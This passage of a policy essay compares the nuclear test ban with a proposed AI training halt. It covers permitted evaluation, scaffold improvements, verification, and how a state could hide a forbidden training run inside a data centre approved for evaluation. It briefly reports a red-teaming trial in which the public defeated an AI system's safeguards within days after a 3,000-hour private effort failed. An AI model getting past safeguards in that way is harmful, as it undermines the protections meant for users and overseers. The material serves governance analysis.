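An exception for AI evaluation and safety work would resemble those experiments. The closest equivalent to the fuze is a better scaffold, which would remain legal under a limit on training even if the halt had no exceptions. Negotiators who focused on wording the safety exception could therefore miss this larger gap.

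| How capability grew without tests | Nuclear example | Nearest AI equivalent | Effect of a limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better parts around an old core | New fuze for the W76 | Scaffolds, tools and sensors | None |
| A change to a tested core | Low-yield W76-2 | Post-training | Limits large changes only |
| Better knowledge of an old core | American simulations and experiments | Evaluation | None, unless evaluators train the model heavily |
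| A new core close to a tested one | French TNA and TNO | Small new models that use saved data and methods | Limits their size |

The comparison is weakest for new cores. French designers based their warheads on a charge they had already tested, whereas a small new model would start out much less capable than the largest old ones.

The claim that nothing else would close these routes is the easiest to dispute. Congress stopped two American weapons by refusing to pay for them, and laboratory directors were wary of designs they could not certify. An AI halt could include other restraints too. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on that draft, would also monitor inference if catastrophically dangerous models already existed. Inspectors would look for forbidden work, such as developing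 biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. According to the paper, it would be far less burdensome to avoid training the dangerous models in the first place.

Neither proposal would prevent an army from writing better planning software around a model it already had. The nuclear cases therefore support a narrower conclusion than the four premises suggest. A halt that limited only the size of training runs would leave armed forces several ways to improve, and extra rules could block some of them.

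### Banning the test or banning the making

The CTBT bans nuclear test explosions but leaves warhead design and production lawful. An AI halt would do the reverse, banning the creation of large new models but letting people test existing ones. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a treaty that stopped states from making new types of warhead but let them explode old ones as often as they liked. Even then, AI testing would be less limited, because an explosion destroys the warhead, whereas a model is unchanged however many times it is tested.

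This feedback can make a large difference. Suppose engineers have 20 ideas for changing a system. Five would each improve its performance by 4%, and the other 15 would each reduce it by 4%, but nobody knows in advance which are which. If the engineers adopt all 20 without testing, performance falls by about a third (1.04⁵ × 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.66). If they can test each change and keep only the good ones, it rises by about 22% (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22). Without tests, sensible engineers would leave the system alone unless they could predict the effect of a change very well.

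Weapons designers lost the feedback from nuclear tests when testing stopped, and they needed simulations, large experimental facilities and yearly reviews partly to replace it. They also had to stay close to familiar designs, and the government preferred Livermore's replacement warhead to the more novel one from Los Alamos. AI developers under a halt could try an unfamiliar scaffold in an afternoon and discard it if it failed. They would still lack realistic tests of some military uses, since no exercise fully reproduces what an enemy will do.

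The nuclear test ban still lets states manufacture warheads and enlarge their arsenals, but an AI halt would stop developers from making the large new models that have produced much of AI's progress. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a newer model raised the score more than a better harness did. Engineers can use testing to find the best way to use an old model, but testing cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. Progress under a halt would therefore probably be quick at first and slow down as engineers used up the easy improvements.

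Confidence in AI systems might also rise during a halt. Leading developers now replace their best models every few months, so an armed force must keep learning how new ones fail. If the model stayed the same, testers could study it for years, and commanders could decide which tasks to trust it with. The United States, by contrast, had to spend billions of dollars a year on laboratories partly to keep confidence in its warheads from declining.

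Ordinary use of AI models would provide still more feedback. According to the State Department's commentary on the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the test ban does not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, but designers get no data from such use because no state has used one since 1945. An armed force could use an AI model every day to plan deliveries or search intelligence reports, and learn from the model's mistakes. Removing evaluation from the list of permitted work would therefore achieve little unless governments also restricted use.

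### Detecting a forbidden training run

Distant sensors can often detect a nuclear explosion. The test ban's monitoring network picked up all six of North Korea's announced tests, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Uranium enrichment also leaves distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away. Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 advanced AI chips, but locating it would not reveal what the chips were computing.

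This difference makes permitted AI work a better cover for cheating. Baker recalls that before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to facilities that international inspectors visited. A government could similarly hide a forbidden training run in a data centre approved for evaluation, unless inspectors could check all its chips.

Writers disagree about how much of nuclear arms control still applies despite this difficulty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend it as their main model because it provides the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks they could trust. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. But they accept that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under a treaty on medium-range missiles, for example,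 inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No measurement of an AI model can yet show as conclusively whether it will cause harm.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that nuclear arms control is a good source of ideas for rules and crisis communication but a poor guide to enforcement, because "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". He would rather restrict dangerous uses, starting with a rule that a human must authorise lethal force. In his view, states would benefit from following this rule even if their rivals did not. It would also apply to old models, which a limit on training would not restrict.

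Baker is more hopeful about inspections. He concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. His plan depends on chips, not yet developed, that can keep a trustworthy record of their activity without exposing private data. Amir's objection is strongest against rules about what a model can do. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to count operations but not to understand the model.

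If Baker is right, permitted work becomes more important, because a state that could not secretly train a large model would have to look for advantages in the models it already had.

### Other differences between warheads and models

Warhead design had matured by the time testing stopped, but AI is still improving fast, so a halt would prevent more new capability than the test ban did. It would also leave more to discover about existing models, because people have studied the newest ones for months rather than decades. Judging by ARC-AGI-3, the lost training would probably matter more than those discoveries, but that is only one test. Fujimoto and Benz cite a related warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may change greatly while diplomats are still negotiating.

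Warheads age, which gave the United States a reason to keep its laboratories, inspect old parts and restore its factories. An AI model's parameters do not decay, so governments could cut permitted work sharply without losing the models they already had. This weakens the case for a programme as large as stockpile stewardship. Defence ministries would still want to update their models, because a model's knowledge goes out of date and opponents learn its weaknesses.

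Software also spreads much faster than hardware. Workers had to install the new fuze one warhead at a time, whereas an army could install a better scaffold on all its computers in a day, though its supply of chips would still limit how many copies it could run. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once developed. He expects this to seriously strain agreements that rely on moral disapproval.

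Easy copying could also change who benefits from a halt. The test ban preserved the advantage of states with large test archives. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a halt would at first preserve that lead. But a spy who stole an American model's parameters would have a working copy, whereas one with drawings of a warhead would still need plutonium and a factory.

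Ownership also differs. McNamara notes that governments control nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and have interests that may conflict with safety. This makes it harder to restrain permitted work through public budgets. A company could fund a better scaffold with revenue from banks and hospitals, then sell it to an army, and a legislature could not stop the project just by withholding money. But foreign inspectors would probably find it easier to enter a commercial data centre than a weapons laboratory.

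Unlike warheads, AI systems can also do some of the research themselves, and this difference could speed up progress during a halt more than any other. The weapons laboratories worried about losing knowledge as their experts retired, whereas developers under an AI halt could have thousands of copies of an existing model testing new scaffolds. Agents running Claude have already done useful safety research at low cost. *The Closing Window* lists AI research among the kinds of inference that inspectors might have to detect.

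### Forbidding an event or a purpose

The test ban forbids a physical event, a nuclear explosion, so an inspector who established that one had taken place would not need to ask whether its purpose was safety, mining or a new weapon. The drawback is that the ban leaves states free to improve their weapons by any other means.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, covers much more than the test ban because it outlaws the development of weapons as well as their production. It bars states from developing or keeping germs and toxins that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although much of the early work is the same.

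The Biological Weapons Convention is also much harder to enforce, partly because it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme for about two decades, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Finke reports that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violations, and that Russia has made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Inspections might have exposed some of the cheating, so this record does not prove that rules about purpose are unworkable. But inspectors would still have had to judge what a laboratory's germs were for.

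Scher and colleagues would limit the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors could count, but allow exceptions for safety evaluations, which officials would have to judge by purpose. Rules could instead limit what a trained model can do, but Finke points out that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests as a precedent for their limits. In one respect that treaty resembles an AI halt more closely than the CTBT does, because it allowed states to continue the same activity on a smaller scale. They credit it with hindering the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat". But American designers kept testing below the cap until 1992, while more accurate missiles were making very large explosions less useful. AI developers could likewise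 keep improving small models for tasks that do not need a large one.

Negotiators also tend to ban what they can detect. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 test ban exempted underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers then moved their tests underground. Their draft focuses on training, which is easier to monitor than inference. If states accepted it, they would have a similar reason to shift their effort to inference.

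### The case for permitting evaluation

Governments might refuse a halt that banned evaluation. The United States, Britain and Russia all attached conditions protecting their weapons laboratories to the zero-yield test ban. A defence ministry would be even less likely to accept a rule against checking whether its own AI systems worked. If it did, it might keep using a system whose failures it did not understand.

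Governments would also need evaluation to decide when a halt could end. If the halt were meant to last until researchers could control more powerful AI, someone would have to measure their progress. Finke describes how difficult this can be. In one trial, people together spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and nobody defeated them on all ten test cases. When the organisers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If evaluators had stopped after the private trial, they would have overestimated the system's safety.

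*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly expects the list of permitted activities to grow as people understand AI better. It also asks whether a secure, closely monitored project to build a more general AI could continue during a halt. Officials could not responsibly permit such a project without testing what it produced. An exception for it would carry the same risk as the one China wanted for peaceful nuclear explosions, because participants would gain knowledge they could also use for weapons.

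Governments could reduce that risk by giving some evaluations to an international body. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the body's officials could test models trained during the agreement. They might give governments a summary of the results, but no state would receive another state's model without the owner's permission. The tests would help the body decide whether its limits were still low enough, without showing every army how to get more from the models. Armed forces could still run their own tests on the old models they already had.

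A halt could also let evaluators test a model but forbid anyone to train on the test tasks. Inspectors could enforce that ban for training runs whose data they reviewed in advance, but they would have much more trouble enforcing it for small runs that nobody oversees.
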